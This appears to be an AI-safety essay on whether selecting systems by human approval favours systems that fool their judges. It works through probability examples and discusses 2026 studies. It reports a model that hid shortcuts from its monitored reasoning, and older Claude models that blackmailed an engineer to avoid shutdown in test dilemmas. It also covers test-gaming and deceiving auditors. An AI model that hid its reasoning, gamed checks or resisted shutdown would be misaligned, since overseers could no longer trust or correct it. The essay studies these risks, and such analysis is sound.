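AI systems are better at carrying out research than at devising it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models' progress on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Open-ended questions are harder. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

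*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a calculation used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold run more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, people came up with Muon, a new training algorithm that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that if agents like this one design a data-free system today, many of their best ideas will be ones that people have already published.

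## Does selecting by human judgment favour systems that fool the judges?

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for AI that knows little about people. Their case rests on the difference between what people would want on reflection and the procedures they use to check whether they are getting it, such as looking at a design and approving it. The two usually agree, but people approve some designs that aren't good, and an AI that has learned to predict approval can find those designs.

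In the transit example, engineers run the AI on invented data for one city, then on more unusual data to see whether it still works. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures, but this is weaker evidence that they are good if the AI has information about what planners like. Suppose planners review designs drawn at random from everything the AI might produce, 20% of which are good, and approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI has no information about planners, a bad design looks good only by luck, say 10% of the time, and 69% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has information about what planners like, they might approve 80% of its bad designs while applying the same standards, and then only 22% of the approved designs are good.

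The error favours systems that win approval because the engineers have no other measure. People also dislike being fooled, so an AI that had fully captured their preferences wouldn't fool them, but only if those captured preferences included this dislike. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the score, the more it may reflect skill at passing exams instead of knowledge of the subject.

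Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that no useful audit can be fully independent, because a system whose outputs agree with people's preferences already contains some information about those preferences. That is true, but information about the judges weakens an audit when the task itself doesn't explain it. AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals probably comes mostly from Go itself, so it doesn't make a professional's opinion of its play less trustworthy. Garrabrant later said he hadn't meant plain mutual information as the measure, and a participant in the same discussion suggested something closer to the mutual information that remains once you know physics and other background facts. The estimate for the KGS games likewise counted only what human moves add to a self-play network's predictions.

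### How much weaker is the outer loop?

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because engineers still reject and debug designs that look bad to them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop pressure "weaker, and therefore less worrying" than pressure inside the training loop, and add that a system with human models faces the pressure more often. AlphaGo Zero's training is consistent with outer-loop pressure being weaker, since the algorithm adjusted the weights a thousand times for every checkpoint it saved, and people probably looked closely at very few checkpoints.

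But counting occasions doesn't show how much each one matters. MacDermott's example allows a better comparison. In it, one training idea in ten works and the test is right 90% of the time. The table extends the example to include systems that fool the test.

| What the developers do | Aligned | Misaligned, but passes | Misaligned, and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first system whatever its result | 10% | 9% | 81% |
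| Discard systems until one passes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Train against an easily evaded test | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Selection does favour systems that fool the judges, making them 5.6 times as common, from 9% to 50%. It favours aligned systems that pass by the same factor, because the test doesn't distinguish between them. Training against the test is worse because it turns the 81% that would have failed into systems that pass.

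The more attempts a team is willing to make, the more likely it is to release a misaligned system. A team that trains one system and gives up if it fails has a 9% chance of doing so. With up to five attempts the chance is 31%, and for a team that never gives up it is 50%. A system that passes has the same 50% chance of being misaligned in all three cases, but a team willing to make more attempts is more likely to release a system at all.

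MacDermott illustrates the difference between selection and training with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that shows the sentence and announces the prize. The first person to walk past gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money.

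Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers are somewhere between Alice and Bob, because they debug failed systems instead of throwing them away. The systems never see the poster, but the engineers do. Suppose they repair every system that fails until it passes, and a share x of the repairs to misaligned systems remove the real fault while the rest only hide it. Out of 100 systems, 10 were aligned from the start and 81 were misaligned and failed, so about 10 + 81x end up aligned:

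- If every repair is cosmetic (x = 0), 10% are aligned, the same as after training against the test.
- If one repair in five is real, 26% are.
- If half are real, about 50% are, which is what the team would have got by discarding the failures.

Outer-loop pressure is therefore weaker when engineers discard a failed system, but it can be just as bad when they patch one. The share of patches that are real repairs probably depends on whether the engineers understand why the system failed. An engineer who finds the bug behind a strange transit design can fix it, but one who keeps changing settings until the strange designs stop appearing may leave the underlying problem in place.

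### Worse tests and less convenient candidates

MacDermott's numbers favour the test, but he also considers a harder case. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds of alignment go from 1:99 to 2:99, and a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He accepts that the outlook is bleak for anyone who believes those numbers. He was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment can only stop developing AI or train against the detector.

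He also suggests that several decent detectors could replace one very good one, provided they are independent. In the harder case, seven independent tests that each double the odds would raise them to 128:99, a probability of 56%. A panel of seven people is unlikely to achieve this, because if all seven trust a confident explanation, the last six approvals add little evidence to the first.

Training ideas may also succeed or fail together. One commenter expected that either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy, so testing would still help.

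This correlation can greatly reduce the chance of ending up with an aligned system. Suppose there is an even chance that no idea works and an even chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%, but a team that keeps trying until something passes now has only a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned system, because a misaligned system eventually passes even when no idea works. A system that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before, but one that passes after ten failures has only about a 19% chance, because a long run of failures makes it more likely that no idea works. More generally, as a reply to MacDermott points out, every failure should lower your estimate of how good your ideas are.

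The example also leaves out how developers learn from earlier scores. MacDermott answers that overfitting to validation data has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. The studies of reused test sets support him, but they measured how far models had adapted to particular examples. Human judges can share a blind spot, and replacing them with new judges who also have it would not reveal it.

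The same reply doubts that developers can keep training and testing apart. It argues that what matters is the odds of alignment before the test and how much a pass multiplies them. Training on a test usually reduces the multiplier but can increase the initial odds. If it made every system pass but raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, it would beat the 50% achieved by selection. The reply considers this most plausible early in training, while a system is too weak to evade the test and its values can still change. It adds that a lab may be able to afford to discard only a few very expensive training runs, and that using failures to work out which ideas are bad is better than drawing another idea at random.

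These are good objections to a rule against ever training on a test. They don't affect the calculation for selection, which gives 50% under MacDermott's assumptions whatever else a lab does.

The reply also describes tests that are worse than useless because misaligned systems pass them more often than aligned ones, such as a test that rewards confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned system with some small faults will admit to them, while a misaligned one can admit nothing. If misaligned systems were twice as likely to pass, selection would lower the odds of alignment from 1:9 to 1:18, or from a 10% chance to about 5%. People who reward confidence and polish could easily be running a test like this, even if none of the candidates had trained on it.

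### Garrabrant and Shah on the source of human information

In a 2021 discussion of human models with Garrabrant, Shah mainly argued that how much a system models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. An AI that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if people grade its work, while an AI that does sales or marketing has to learn about people whoever grades it.

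Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. People can grade only a system's results, or also the reasoning that led to them. A result in physics can be right or wrong regardless of who is looking, but any way of grading reasoning may depend on how people think. Shah accepted this and said he hadn't appreciated it before. He guessed that grading the reasoning might mean ten times as much human information for physics, and might add 1% for sales. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and he said at the time that he had made up the ten.

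In these terms, AlphaGo Zero's checkpoint gate grades results. A strong player who reviews each network's games and keeps the networks whose style she likes grades something closer to the process, so her verdicts carry more information about her. By Shah's argument, that information would still matter less for a Go program than for one that writes advertisements, because playing Go well doesn't require a model of anybody's taste.

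Garrabrant was not too worried about information that enters a system because its designers took inspiration from people, for example from what people know about making decisions. Much of what the outer loop adds to data-free systems is of this kind, including AlphaGo Zero's image-recognition architecture and the idea of practising with varied partners in Overcooked. His reassurance doesn't obviously apply to changes engineers make because a judge disliked what she saw. Those changes carry information about the judge, and they are what Kumar and Garrabrant originally worried about.

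By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to inspect a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that reasons about people honestly from one that is trying to manipulate them. This is a reason to keep people out of a system's thinking, since any human model found inside it would then be a warning sign. A system trained without human data is a natural candidate for this check, provided the outer loop hasn't introduced a human model.

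Shah was more optimistic about overseeing systems that do model people, and thought it unlikely that systems without human models could do enough useful work. He granted that systems without human models would be safer at somewhat above human ability. Far beyond that, he found them more frightening, since a system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly. Garrabrant said he wouldn't want to rely on avoiding human models forever. He also acknowledged the risk that a system which works out how to reason without human guidance may reason in an alien way that people find hard to follow.

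### Fooling by accident and fooling by skill

Judges can select a misleading output only if some candidate produces one. A candidate can do this by accident, when a bad output happens to look good, or by skill, when the system has learned what convinces whoever is checking.

A system can mislead its judges by accident, even if it has no information about people or about being judged, so training without human data doesn't prevent this. Someone who judged AlphaGo Zero's candidate architectures by how closely they resembled professional players would have picked a weaker one. Some participants in Booth and colleagues' study may have made a similar mistake when they settled on a reward function that works only if food and water are close together.

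Misleading judges through skill is different, because a system needs information about its judges to do it reliably. A program that has only played Go against itself has had no opportunity to acquire that information. If the skill is very rare, choosing among a few finished networks can't make it common. That limit is much less reassuring once the judges' verdicts influence the design. Designers know what impresses people, and language models that write code for them also encode this knowledge. Either could build it into a system without any intent to deceive.

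Self-play can also teach deception without human data. Programs that learn poker by playing against themselves learn to bluff, because their opponent can't see their cards. An auditor who sees only part of a system's behaviour is in a somewhat similar position to that opponent. Bluffing at poker gives a program no reason to bluff its auditors, and the habit may not carry over at all. Still, training without human data doesn't guarantee that a system can't mislead. In the 2021 discussion, another participant worried that an AI that reasons about agents in general might manipulate whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning is already scary, though less so than reasoning about people.

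A second check is more useful for a system that knows little about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant's argument implies. Suppose such a system's bad outputs look good only by accident, and each gets past any one check 10% of the time. Two checks that fail for unrelated reasons would then let through only 1%. A system that misleads by skill may get past both, because it can adapt to each.

For many data-free systems, the second check can be objective. A few hundred games would have exposed the weaker Go design, and moving the food would have exposed the bad reward function. Checking is harder without an objective measure. If people pick the theorem-proving system whose theorems strike them as deepest, they can check their verdict only by asking other mathematicians, who may be impressed by the same superficial features. A player who keeps the network whose style she enjoys isn't being fooled,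 because she is getting what she wants, but her choice shouldn't be treated as evidence that the network is strong or safe.

### Evidence from training against a test

Two findings from 2026 show how a test can lose its value, but both come from language models trained on human text and concern training rather than selection. Baum (2026) sets out the theory behind them in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, arguing that when breaking a rule earns more than the expected penalty from an imperfect monitor, training on reward can favour violations that the monitor misses.

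Something like this happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read to see what a model is doing. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

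Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the first model stop mentioning them. Anyone who judged the first model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Nobody in this episode trained several models and kept the one whose reasoning looked cleanest. Doing so could have favoured models that leave shortcuts out of their reasoning, since about one shortcut in nine already went unmentioned at the start. But selection could only have used existing differences between the candidates, whereas training pushed the same model in the same direction at every step. The effect of selection would have depended on how much models vary in how often they leave shortcuts unmentioned, which we can't tell from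 this run.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model against a test. The test used fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the bad option, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. The researchers then had the model write its responses under extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses included more reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with more data.

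Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

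Training worked better with data in which the user, rather than the model, faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 as much data, and it also did better on a separate assessment of its behaviour.

This comparison comes closer to the outer loop, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and compared the resulting models on the test. Models trained on two very different versions both scored about 1%. A developer looking at that score alone would have had no basis for choosing between them, and only a separate audit showed that one model was better behaved. This suggests that a test which has become a training target is also a poor guide for selection. It doesn't show what happens when a test is used only for selection, which is how people would usually judge a data-free system.

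Researchers can now better measure one side of Kumar and Garrabrant's comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to scheme, more or less common. The framework could measure how strongly a training run favours a misleading habit, but it doesn't cover the pressure people create by choosing which finished systems to keep.
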